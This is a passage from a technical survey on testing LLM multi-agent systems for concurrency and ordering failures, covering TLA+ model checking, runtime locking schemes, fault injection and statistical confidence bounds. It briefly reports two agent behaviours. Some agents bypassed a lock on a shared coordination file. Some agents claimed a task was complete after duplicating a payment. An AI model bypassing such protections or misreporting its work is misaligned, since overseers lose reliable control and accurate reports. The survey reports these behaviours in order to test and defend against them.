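A tester can try every order if the system is small enough. Bounded model checking replaces the real system with a simplified model and explores every state the model can reach, within fixed limits on the model's size. A state is everything recorded in the model at one moment, such as the account balance, the messages waiting for each agent and how far each agent has got. The checker starts from the initial state, takes each step that any agent could take next, and does the same from every new state. If a state breaks a rule, the checker reports a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state.

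Checking every order of a simplified protocol takes far less work than running each order separately, because many orders pass through the same states. Suppose four agents take ten private steps each, and the model records only how many steps each agent has taken. The steps can occur in about 4.7 × 10^21 different orders, but the model has only 11^4 = 14,641 states. Models of real protocols have more states because they also track messages and stored values.

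A checker can save work by merging orders that reach the same state, but only because the state doesn't record the order of events that led to it. A real agent's context does record that order, so two orders that leave identical files can still leave the agent with different prompts. To merge such orders, a simplified model of the protocol has to leave out almost everything in the context.

### Turning a decision into branches

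TLA+ is a language for describing a system as states and steps, and TLC is its model checker. Engineers often write in PlusCal, which looks like pseudocode and is translated automatically into TLA+.

TLC can't run a language model, so the engineer replaces each of an agent's decisions with a list of possible outcomes. In the account example, agent B has to deduct $30 from the balance it read, and its part might look like this:

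```
B_reads:
    seen := balance;
B_decides:
    either
        balance := seen - 30;     \* write the new balance
    or
        goto B_reads;             \* read the balance again
    or
        skip;                     \* leave it for a person
    end either;
```

TLC follows all three branches from every state, so it tries every listed answer under every order. If agent A can write its refund between B's two steps, TLC will find the lost refund.

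With any list of permitted answers, someone has to check whether the real model would give the answers in a counterexample, because TLC doesn't account for how likely each answer is. TLC also can't explore answers that nobody listed.

### How TraceFix works

Someone has to write the simplified model, and few developers know TLA+. TraceFix, which Xia and colleagues presented in May 2026, gives this job to a language model. It starts from a written description of a task and goes through six stages:

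1. The language model writes a topology, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels on which they can send each other messages. Ordinary code checks the list for mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
2. The language model writes a protocol in PlusCal, with each agent's steps for sending, receiving, locking and unlocking.
3. TLC checks the protocol.
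4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model reads the counterexample and edits the protocol. The topology stays the same, and TLC checks again.
5. Once the protocol passes, the software copies each agent's steps into that agent's prompt.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow.

TLC checks that the agents can never all get stuck, that no two agents hold the same lock, that no agent finishes while holding one, and that no message remains unread at the end. By default, each channel can hold three messages. A protocol that exceeds this limit fails the check, so the limit can't silently hide part of its behaviour.

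### An agent that leaves too early

One task has seven agents writing a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. They share six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in the first protocol, with a 97-step counterexample. The important steps are these:

1. The data analyst answers one request from each researcher and exits.
2. The reviewer asks researcher D to revise a section.
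3. Researcher D sends the analyst a new request and waits for the figures.
4. The reviewer waits for D's revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

None of the agents can continue. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps a separate flag for each researcher and exits only when all four have finished. A second repair fixed a similar fault in the reviewer, which exited after counting a set number of approvals. After both repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

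A live test in which the reviewer accepted every section would have missed this fault. The fault probably depends more on the reviewer's answer than on the order of steps, because an analyst that stops after four requests will leave a fifth unanswered no matter when it arrives.

A fault in another task does depend on order. A developer agent locked the code repository and then asked for the build server, while an agent that builds and tests the code locked them in the opposite order. They deadlock only if each takes its first lock before either gets its second. TLC found this case, but none of nine live runs with the faulty protocol ended in deadlock. Those runs completed less of the task when the researchers made tools fail.

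### TraceFix's results

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in 16 families, including software builds, drug discovery and the dining philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6 designed a protocol for each. Thirty of the protocols (62.5%) passed TLC's check on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The first-attempt pass rate was much lower for harder tasks, falling from 14 of the 16 easy tasks to four of the 16 hard ones.

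All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, because the model reliably made agents take locks in alphabetical order, a standard way to prevent deadlock. Every protocol that needed repair involved messages. Twenty of the 29 repair attempts were for deadlocks.

The final protocols had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and TLC checked each in under a minute. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. That is much cheaper than running agents thousands of times in different orders, though it tests much less of the system.

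The researchers then ran agents on all 48 tasks under four arrangements, with two models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini. The last column includes livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
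| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol in prompts, with a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompts, no topology check | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Central program handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The central program prevented the most deadlocks but often left tasks unfinished because it could not adapt when a tool failed. With a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and centrally controlled arrangements, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The researchers credit the verified protocol for the smaller drop. But the agents without a topology check also had prompts based on that protocol, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the monitor, not TLC.

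To isolate the benefit of checking, the researchers ran a separate experiment on 15 tasks, comparing a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed, using the same monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest when no tools failed, probably because unusual sequences of messages are less common without retries.

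### What the simplified model leaves out

Even with verified protocols, about one run in seven in that experiment got stuck. TLC had checked the written steps, but the agents didn't always follow them. The monitor checks which agents may send each message and take each lock, but not whether they do so in the right order. Xia and colleagues blame this gap for the 8.8% of monitored runs that got stuck. They suggest tracking each agent's place in its protocol so that the monitor could also reject steps taken out of order.

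TLC also doesn't check whether the agents' work is correct. Suppose agents A and B both read the balance without a lock and take one only while writing. They never deadlock, never hold the lock at the same time and always release it, so the protocol passes all four checks but can still lose the refund. A tester could add a rule that the balance must end at $90, but would first have to add the balance to the model.

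TraceFix does not require the agents ever to finish. A reviewer may reasonably reject a draft many times, so a rule against endless loops would fail some correct protocols. Without such a rule, TLC can pass a protocol in which agents exchange revisions forever.

Simplifying a protocol to make it easier to check can remove the behaviour that mattered. Five of the 29 repair attempts were made because TLC ran out of time, not because it found a violation. Some repairs then removed branches or retries, which made the check faster but the protocol less faithful to the task. In the paired experiment, verification gave no benefit on one task with this history and only a moderate benefit on another.

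The limits can also make some protocols seem easier to check than they are. The researchers reran five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages per channel, allowing five minutes for each check. Four passed at every limit. The fifth, a manufacturing task with 16 channels, ran out of time even at the default limit of three, so its earlier pass probably relied on a smaller limit or simpler retries.

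### How large a model TLC can check

Khan and *S-Bus* use TLC to check rules for shared data. S-Bus is a server that stores shared items and logs which version of each item an agent has read. S-Bus rejects an agent's write to one item if any other item in that agent's log has changed since the agent read it. The agent must then read again and retry.

*Token Coherence* (2026) applies rules from computer memory caches to agents that share a document. Its author checked the rules for three agents and one document. The author believes they would also hold for ten agents, but adds, "I have not verified it and will not claim it".

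| Specification | Agents | Other limits | States explored | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Token Coherence* | 3 | 1 document | about 2,400 | Yes |
| Khan, largest complete check | 2 | 1 stored value, 3 operations | 9.3 million | Yes |
| Khan, larger attempts | 3 | 6 or 9 operations | over 150 million each | No, stopped after 10 minutes |
| *S-Bus* | 3 | 3 items | 20.8 million | Yes |
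| *S-Bus*, reduced | 4 | 3 items, fewer versions and retries | 2.8 million | Yes |
| TraceFix, largest protocol | 7 | 6 locks, 17 channels | 7.7 million | Yes |

TraceFix checks protocols with up to seven agents, partly because it tracks locks and messages but not the contents of shared data. S-Bus needed tighter limits to go from three agents to four.

These limits matter more when TLC finds no failure. A failure found with two agents remains possible with ten, but finding none with three agents doesn't rule out a failure that needs four, such as four agents each waiting for the next in a circle.

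A mathematical proof can remove the limit on the number of agents. Khan proved two properties of S-Bus for any number of agents. Software checked the whole proof except for one basic assumption about functions. The proof covers the algorithm, and only tests check that the running code matches it. The proof also covers only reads visible to the server.

### Preventing bad orders at runtime

If software can stop agents from interfering with each other, there may be little point in searching for the orders of events that cause interference. In one experiment with S-Bus, four agents planned different parts of a data pipeline. With the check for outdated reads turned off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from an agent that had read an outdated version of another part. With the check on, none of the 638 accepted writes did, though S-Bus rejected about 15 writes per trial.

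Databases mostly use two methods to enforce a serial result. With locking, an agent must lock whatever it reads or writes and hold the locks until it finishes. With abort-and-retry, agents work without locks, and if something an agent read has changed, the system discards that agent's work and restarts the agent. Lyu and colleagues argue that both methods suit short database transactions better than agents, whose tasks take minutes and whose actions can be hard to undo.

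Their system, CoAgent, ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by running one at a time in that order. Suppose A ranks first and both agents have read the $100 balance. When A writes $120, CoAgent notifies B of the change, and B recalculates instead of starting again. CoAgent sends these notices only from agents earlier in the order to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep reacting to each other's corrections forever.

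If a write by an earlier agent arrives late, CoAgent can undo the later agents' writes, apply the late one and then restore the right order. This works only if a tool has a way to reverse its effects. Tools without one, such as those that send email or make payments, have to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

The researchers designed ten pairs of tasks to conflict and ran ten trials of each method on each pair. All speed and token figures are relative to running the agents one after another.

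| Method | Speed | Tokens | Share of trials passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | about the same | 13% |
| Locking | 1.04 times | higher | far above no coordination |
| Abort-and-retry | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | far above no coordination |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | about 5 points below one-after-another |

Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so each soon holds a lock that blocks the other's first write. Abort-and-retry caused 0.95 restarts per trial, and each restart threw away work the agent had already done.

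On the canary task, running the agents one after another took 50.2 seconds, locking took 53.1 and abort-and-retry took 63.7. CoAgent took 32.8 seconds, only one second longer than the uncoordinated run, which left the faulty image in place. After receiving a notice about the repaired image, CoAgent's agent B changed one setting and kept the rest of its work.

### Why two studies disagree about cost

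Khan found much less overhead than Lyu and colleagues did, using a method similar to abort-and-retry that checks for stale reads when an agent writes. On the editor-and-reviewer, support-ticket and planner-and-executor workloads, the cost per session was indistinguishable from that of unprotected runs with both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more sensitive comparison with GPT-4o found that the method used about 8% more tokens on the planner-and-executor workload, compared with 83% more for abort-and-retry in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

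The difference has at least three causes. One is that conflicts were more common in Lyu and colleagues' tests, because they designed every pair of tasks to clash. Another is that an abort in those tests discarded an agent's whole task, whereas Khan's check rejected a single operation.

The third cause makes Khan's low figures less impressive. In the editor-and-reviewer workload, the check dropped the reviewer's write in every session, so the review never reached the shared document. Each session cost about the same as an unprotected one because the model had already generated the review. A fair cost comparison should include the work needed to finish the task.

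Khan's high-contention test did count the retries, and token use roughly doubled when nearly every attempt failed. The two studies are therefore broadly compatible at high contention, although they count aborts differently.

Their results for locking also depend on the workload and on what they measure. Khan's locking raised the cost of the support-ticket workload by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude, but made little difference to the other two workloads. In the high-contention test, locking added almost no tokens, but the estimated running time grew several-fold with 16 agents.

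### What still needs testing

Runtime protection is only as good as its rules. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of check on 16 infrastructure operations. In one example, an agent plans to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before the agent does so, another program either adds a harmless audit note or marks the validation as failed.

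A check that blocks the release after any change to the snapshot's record stops both cases. In the scripted tests, this kind of check also blocked 80% of the harmless changes. A check that tested only the conditions for a safe release blocked none of the harmless changes and stopped every unsafe change that those conditions covered. But it missed all five extra hazards that the researchers had left out of its rules, so testers still have to look for conditions that nobody wrote down.

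When the language model reported which version number it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because the model sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe writes under the same conditions.

Agents can also bypass a protection or misunderstand it. Cursor found that some of its agents updated a shared coordination file without taking the lock. Replacing the locks with a check at each write reduced the overhead, but Cursor reports that the agents remained confused. CoAgent relies on agents to judge whether a change affects their work, and in five of its 100 trials an agent misjudged a notice it received. A tester could vary when these notices arrive, since an agent may handle a notice correctly if it arrives before a tool call but not if it arrives after.

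Khan's check missed a stale read in three of 100 support-ticket sessions because it examined only writes to the shared store. In those sessions, the agent that read the old ticket wrote nothing to the store and passed its decision to the next agent in a message.

The protection is also a concurrent program, so some orders of events can make it fail too. S-Bus can run on three servers, so that another takes over if the main one fails. Its TLA+ model includes a sequence in which the new main server accepts a write before it has the log of what the agent read. Khan estimates that the new server lacks this log for about five milliseconds. All 30 live trials with a forced takeover passed, but random timing would rarely produce a write in so short a period. A tester could instead take the sequence from the model and make the real servers follow it.

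## Injecting faults to provoke unusual orders

The S-Bus failure can happen only after a server goes down, so a tester has to make the server fail first, not just rearrange the steps of a healthy run.

A fault is something that goes wrong in the system or its surroundings, such as a crash, a lost or late message, or a wrong reply. A reordering changes only the sequence of steps that would have happened anyway. In the earlier notation, V(T, F, R, σ), injecting a fault changes F and reordering the steps changes σ.

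A delay can change the order of a run's steps or add a new step. If an agent's write arrives five seconds late and nothing has timed out, the run contains the same steps in a different order. If the delay exceeds a time limit, the waiting software may send the request again, which adds a step that no reordering of the original run could produce.

Other faults make new orders possible. If an agent stalls while holding a lock, the lock may expire and let another agent start work. The first agent may then resume and write results based on old values. If the system loses and resends a correction, the correction may arrive after the receiving agent has finished the job. Most of the distributed-system bugs in TaxDC appeared only when a fault occurred, so a search without faults would have missed them.

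### A payment that happens twice

Suppose agent B deducts the $30 fee by calling a payment service, and the network delays the request for 90 seconds. B's software waits 10 seconds for a reply. B may attach an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

| Time | Event | Balance without a key | Balance with a key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
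| 0 s | B asks the service to deduct $30, and the request gets stuck | $100 | $100 |
| 10 s | B's software stops waiting | $100 | $100 |
| 12 s | B lists recent payments and finds none | $100 | $100 |
| 15 s | B sends the request again, and it goes through | $70 | $70 |
| 90 s | The first request arrives | $40 | $70 |

Without a key, the customer pays twice even though B checked before retrying. If B had checked at 95 seconds, it would have found the payment and stopped. This is an ordering failure because the same fault leads to a double payment only when B checks before the first request arrives.

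More careful checking can't solve the problem. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing a request that never runs with one that runs after a delay δ. B sees the same things in both cases until the late payment shows up in the service's records. To finish the job in the first case, B has to retry within some time T. If the records lag by λ, B will pay twice in the second case whenever

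δ > T + λ

For example, if B always finishes within five minutes and the records lag by two minutes, any request stuck for more than seven minutes causes a double payment. Waiting longer fully prevents this only if B knows the longest possible delay.

Li also tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When instructed to do everything exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes where the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56% of episodes where the request was still in transit. Offering a key for every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so a tester should count payments in the service's own records.

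Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's choice after a timeout against three things that might have happened to the first request. Applied to a payment, their scoring gives these totals:

| B's choice | First request never ran | Still in transit | Completed but not yet visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry with the same key | 1 payment | 1 payment | 1 payment |
| Retry with a different key | 1 payment | 2 payments | 2 payments |
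| Do nothing more | 0 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |

Keeping the same key is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key calculated from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If a model rewords the payment note when it retries, the recalculated key will be different. Two agents that make the same payment by mistake will also have different keys. The software can solve the first problem by saving the key with the first attempt and reusing it, but catching a duplicate from a second agent requires a key based on the invoice or the customer's order.

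Leaving the choice of key to the model is risky. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the prompt contained the correct key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models reused the correct key every time.

A key also doesn't show whether an action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected crashes and repeated requests at exact points around an agent's action. Simple systems repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, and a fully protected one never did. Xu then switched off only the step that queries the outside service after a crash. The system still never repeated the action, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken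 effect.

### Partitions and history checking

Jepsen, which tested TigerBeetle, is best known for network partitions. It cuts the connections between some of a database's machines and later restores them, while simple test programs keep reading and writing. A history checker such as Elle then looks for contradictions in the results of those reads and writes. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which order of events will cause a failure. Alvaro and Tymon's *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* compares this approach with chaos engineering, in which companies inject faults into live production systems.

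With agents, this approach would run into incomplete logs and writes that are hard to trace, as history checkers usually do. Low volume is another problem, since an agent that acts every ten seconds performs only 360 operations an hour. It would be cheaper to test the agents' shared store with scripted programs first, then run a few real agents on it.

Cutting or disturbing the network may also act at the wrong level to provoke some failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* injected 3,600 low-level faults, and 36% produced no visible symptom in the agents' messages. Retries led to duplicated requests, but duplicated network packets did not. To provoke a double payment, a tester should therefore delay or repeat the request itself.

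### Working backwards from a good outcome

Choosing faults at random wastes many runs on faults that could not change the outcome. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) describes a method that starts from a successful run, traces which events produced the good outcome, and then injects only faults that could have prevented it.

Suppose a worker agent finds some evidence that a decision agent needs. It sends the evidence to a verifier (message a), which passes it on (message b), and it also sends a copy directly to the decision agent (message c). The evidence arrives if

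(a and b) or c

To stop it, the faults have to break both routes. The smallest combinations of losses that do this are a and c, or b and c, so the method tests those two and ignores any single loss. If the system still succeeds, there must be another route, so the method adds it to the formula and calculates new combinations. According to *Improving automated fault injection*, the aim is to guarantee that if the analysis finishes without finding a failure, no bug exists for that input within the limits set on the run.

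*When Messages Go Wrong* includes a system with this layout, but the relevant experiment corrupted messages instead of dropping them. All 18 runs succeeded when only the first handoff to the verifier was corrupted, and none succeeded when every route was corrupted.

Working backwards can make an enormous search manageable. In *monkeys in lab coats ii*, Alvaro and Andrus describe using the method at Netflix on about 100 services. Any combination of services could fail, so there were 2^100 (about 10^30) possibilities. Alvaro and Andrus found 11 critical bugs in 200 experiments. They list "exploring temporal interleavings" as future work, which suggests that these experiments mainly varied which services failed rather than the order of events.

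Agents would make the method harder to apply in three ways:

- An agent's answer may depend on anything in its prompt. If the method treats every message as essential, it will run many tests on losses that make no difference.
- Agents often find substitutes for lost information. In 110 runs of administrative tasks in *When Messages Go Wrong*, the system lost a tool result. The agents later obtained another table in 82 of those runs and succeeded in 74. Each such route costs at least one run to discover.
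- The guarantee needs a fixed response function. Otherwise, a run may survive a fault only because the model happened to answer differently.

To find ordering failures, the method would need faults such as "this message arrives after agent B's write" as well as "this message never arrives". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that the principles of choosing faults by working backwards from an outcome and placing them according to the system's state both carry over to agents.

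### Where agent studies place their faults

Most fault-injection studies of agents measure how much performance falls, and few control timing closely.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems with different architectures. In MetaGPT, agents with fixed roles work in sequence to write code. In Table-Critic, agents answer questions about tables, criticise the answers and refine them. In Camel, two agents take turns. The faults include corrupted instructions, invented facts, lost memory and repeated messages, but none delays a message or swaps the order of two messages.

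AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's replies on their way back to the agent. It has 65 configurations: 48 cover every combination of six fault types, two parts of the reply and four trigger rules, eight use compound faults, and nine vary the fault's position. The project tested five agent systems with four models.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) injected faults into the tools of a single agent. It tested each combination of five tasks, five faults and three models three times, for 225 runs.

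In March 2026, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, proposed treating a stress test as a search with a budget. The tester first writes contracts, which are rules that software can check, such as "a verification step must come before any payment". A fault schedule δ then lists what to disturb at each step, and the search looks for

the δ with the lowest cost(δ) for which some contract fails

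The search has a fixed budget for disturbances, which can include delays, stale results and colliding writes to shared memory. Disturbances use more of the budget when they change more text, trigger more faults or make larger changes to tool results. The budget keeps the disturbances small, so a developer can more easily believe and debug a failure. The researchers reported no experiments, so it is unclear how many runs such a search would need.

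| Study | When a fault strikes | Controls timing relative to other agents' steps? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | At set points, such as an agent's start-up or a handoff | No |
| AgentChaos | At the first matching model call, the first three, all of them, or each with 30% probability | No, these rules count calls |
| Iannillo | Throughout the run | No, there is only one agent |
| Paduraru and colleagues | At chosen steps of the whole run | Partly, but the system still decides which agent acts at each step |

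Counting calls is a particular problem when agents run at once, because under a rule such as "fail the first model call", a small difference in timing can decide whether agent A or agent B gets the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that avoids this problem: it selects faults by acting agent, phase of work or message channel. For example, a tester could delay only the planner's model call during planning, but still couldn't specify that the delay must last until agent B has written.

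The search by Paduraru and colleagues could control order fully if "let agent B act next" were another item that a schedule could contain.

### Faults peculiar to agents

Language models can crash or time out like ordinary services, but they can also return an empty reply, or one that stops partway through and still reads as finished. In the AgentChaos tests, truncated replies reduced success more than any other basic fault, but only 4.3% of attempts to diagnose them were correct. Crashes did less harm because the software usually detected them and retried.

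The harm also depended on the system's design. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults reduced MapCoder's success rate on a coding benchmark by 49 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for EvoMAC, which repeatedly revises its work. The project describes the systems' ranking as identical for all four models, but its figures support this only for MapCoder, which was always the most affected. With GPT-5.2, for example, EvoMAC was the second most affected instead of the least.

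Plausible wrong results from tools are another silent fault. When Iannillo changed tool results slightly, the agent gave a wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs according to the table of outcomes, or 26 according to the text. Results that were obviously garbled did less harm, with 37 of 45 runs correct. Tools that never replied were the most disruptive, with 28 of 45 runs timing out.

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across five agent set-ups, agents passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 48% of those in which a tool returned poor-quality data.

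A stale read resembles these silent faults because the value has the right format and comes without an error message, so nothing prompts the agent to question it. A tester can inject an old balance to see how the agent reacts, but this doesn't show whether the real system would ever produce one.

Lost context means that information disappears from what an agent remembers or receives. When important information went missing, Camel still solved about 67% of the tasks it could normally solve, while MetaGPT solved more than 90%. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared pool of messages, where later agents could find what was missing. But a shared pool can also cause ordering failures, such as stale reads, if agents update it at the same time.

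The most harmful faults in that study were corrupted instructions. When an agent was instructed to trust everything another agent said, MetaGPT solved none of the tasks it normally solves. Table-Critic solved only 6% of its normal share with GPT-5 but 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored the bad instruction. These faults are in place before the agents start, so they reveal little about timing. Repeated and misdirected messages did the least harm, and MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of its normal share. But the researchers tested these message faults only on MetaGPT, which removes duplicate messages automatically.

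Faults are hard to diagnose even with detailed records. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that language models were poor at naming and locating ten types of fault in 275 runs. Comparing a faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input helped with some types. Testers looking for ordering failures should also keep a fault-free run for comparison, so they can find where the two histories first differ.

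### Realism and relevance to ordering

Injected faults may not resemble what happens in real systems. To address this, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the mix of faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on 57,240 discussions of problems and proposed changes in 1,774 open-source tool projects. Under these faults, agents' average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

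However, this mix is a poor guide to ordering failures. About 91% of its faults were permanent, and a tool that is always broken fails whatever the order of events. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred during the tests were temporary or intermittent. The researchers note that public bug reports over-represent reproducible problems, so the brief delays that matter most for ordering are probably missing.

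Each fault injected in a test for ordering failures must be possible, but the faults don't need to occur in realistic proportions, because the test looks for failures that can happen and does not estimate how often they do. Before accepting the double payment as a real bug, a tester should check that a request to the payment service can arrive 90 seconds late. The service's logs or documented time limits may settle this. The DynamoDB outage showed that extreme delays do happen.

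The stronger objection is that these tests measure general robustness. If an agent gives a wrong answer after receiving half a message, the order of other agents' steps may have nothing to do with it. A delay is the fault most likely to change the order of events, yet all 45 of Iannillo's runs with slow tools gave correct answers, because there was no other agent to change anything in the meantime.

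The best way to separate ordering failures from poor robustness is to keep the fault fixed and change only where it falls in the order of steps. In the payment example, the tester delays the first request by 90 seconds in every run, but has B check before the request arrives in some runs and after it arrives in others. If the result changes, order matters, but if a fault such as a truncated message causes the same failure regardless of when the other agents act, the problem is robustness. None of the four studies in the table made this comparison. Faults still help find ordering failures, and in TraceFix's runs a checked protocol helped least when no tools failed.

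Placing a fault adds another choice to the search. With four agents and 100 steps, PCT has at least a 1 in 400 chance of finding a bug of depth 2. If the bug also needs a fault at one particular step, and the tester picks that step at random, the minimum chance falls to 1 in 40,000, the same as for a bug of depth 3. But if only 24 steps touch shared state and only five of them send requests to outside services, the tester can limit order changes to the 24 and faults to the five. The minimum chance then rises to 1 in 480, and about 1,400 runs are enough for 95% confidence.

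## What a clean test result shows

Suppose a team runs 1,400 tests with reordered steps and injected faults, and none of them fails. How much that result shows depends partly on what the tests covered, and testers use "coverage" to mean several different things.

### Kinds of coverage

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that ran at least once, is the most familiar measure, but it helps little here because an ordering failure can come from correct lines running at the wrong time. Other measures count the states the system reached, the pairs of steps that ran in both orders, the combinations of ordering constraints that held in the same run, or the different answers the models gave.

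A small set of tests can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another. In the example of the $100 account, where agent A adds $20 and agent B deducts $30, a tester might do only two runs, one where A finishes before B starts and one where B finishes before A starts. Both runs end at the correct balance of $90.

| Kind of coverage | What it counts | Score of the two runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
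| Code | Lines that ran | All |
| States | Combinations of the balance, each agent's progress and any value an agent has read but not yet used | 8 of 13 |
| Ordered pairs | Pairs of steps by different agents, in each order | 8 of 8 |
| Schedules up to depth 2 | Pairs of ordering constraints that can hold in one run | 12 of 19 |
| Model behaviours | Different answers the model might give to each prompt | One answer per prompt |

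The lost update happens only if A reads before B writes and B reads before A writes. Each condition holds in one of the two runs, but neither run meets both, so the tests miss the bug even though they cover every ordered pair.

Two runs are enough to score 100% on ordered pairs, even with ten agents, as long as the agents never wait for one another. If the tester runs the agents one at a time in some sequence and then in the reverse sequence, every pair of steps by different agents happens in both orders. Tests can therefore reach 100% without any two agents ever overlapping.

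Paduraru and colleagues suggest building tests that cover every contract (a rule that software can check) and every type of action. The two runs would also score well on that measure, since the agents only read and write the account.

Coverage by bug depth comes closest to what an ordering test needs, but it treats the models' answers as fixed. In the two runs, B answers one prompt with a balance of $120 and one with a balance of $100. If B sometimes responds to $100 by asking a person for help, these tests don't show it. A team should therefore report both the depth it searched and how many separate samples of the models' answers it drew.

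### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that still gives N clean runs a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a system has no failures in n independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%, so a company that gives its agents 10,000 jobs a day could still have 30 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

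The 0.3% bound means only that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

It also assumes that the oracle recognises every failure. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles to 60 in 10,000.

Independent samples are harder to get with agents. If a tester tries 1,000 orders with one set of cached answers, the test has 1,000 samples of the order but only one of the models' behaviour. With 20 sets of answers and 50 orders for each, the rule's sample size is 20 for estimating the share of sets that could fail. Even if all 20 pass, up to 14% of the sets the models could produce might still fail in those same orders.

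### Why a biased search does not measure the failure rate

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) deliberately makes rare orders of events more common. In the account example, the agents lose an update in a quarter of runs under PCT, in about 3.3% of runs when they start at random moments within an hour, and in nearly all runs when one program launches them together. The bug is the same in all three cases, so the failure rate under PCT does not predict the rate after release.

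After N PCT runs without a failure, 3/N is an upper bound on how often the system fails when PCT chooses the order of events.

A tester can correct for the bias if they know how often each kind of order occurs in deployment. Suppose the two agents overlap in 3.3% of logged deployment runs. Ordering failures can occur only in those runs, so the tester forces an overlap in every test run. If 300 such runs pass, the tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1% among overlapping runs, and therefore at most 0.033% overall. Without forcing overlaps, the tester would need about 9,000 clean runs to establish the same overall bound.

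In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) propose a similar correction for rare misbehaviour by models. They point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. For agents, the difficult part is getting the logs, because before a system is in use, few teams will know how often its agents overlap.

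### When both the order and the answers vary

PCT's guarantee assumes that the same prompt always produces the same output, but a real model's outputs may vary so that the failure is possible in only some runs. For example, agent B might reread the balance before writing 95% of the time, so a lost update can happen only in the other 5%.

Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn response function permits a failure of depth d. Such a function comes up with probability q. Once it has, PCT finds the failure with probability at least 1/(n · k^(d−1)), where n is the number of agents and k the maximum number of steps. The scheduler makes its random choices without regard to the models' answers, so the two probabilities multiply. Other response functions can only add to the chance of a failure, so

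P(a run finds a failure) ≥ q / (n · k^(d−1))

This bound depends on several assumptions:

- Each run draws new answers, from the same distribution as in deployment.
- The answers depend on the prompts and on chance, but not on the scheduler's choices in any other way.
- No run exceeds n agents or k steps.
- The test has a scheduling point wherever the failure needs one.
- The oracle recognises the failure.

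A live model can meet the first two assumptions even if its answers aren't repeatable, because sampling each answer when its prompt arrives gives the same probabilities as sampling the whole response function at the start. But on an ordinary server, the scheduler can affect an answer by changing which requests share a batch. When this happens, the bound is only approximate.

The table applies the bound to four agents that take 100 steps in total.

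| Bug depth | Runs for 95% confidence if q = 1 | Runs for 95% confidence if q = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | about 240 |
| 2 | about 1,200 | about 24,000 |
| 3 | about 120,000 | about 2.4 million |

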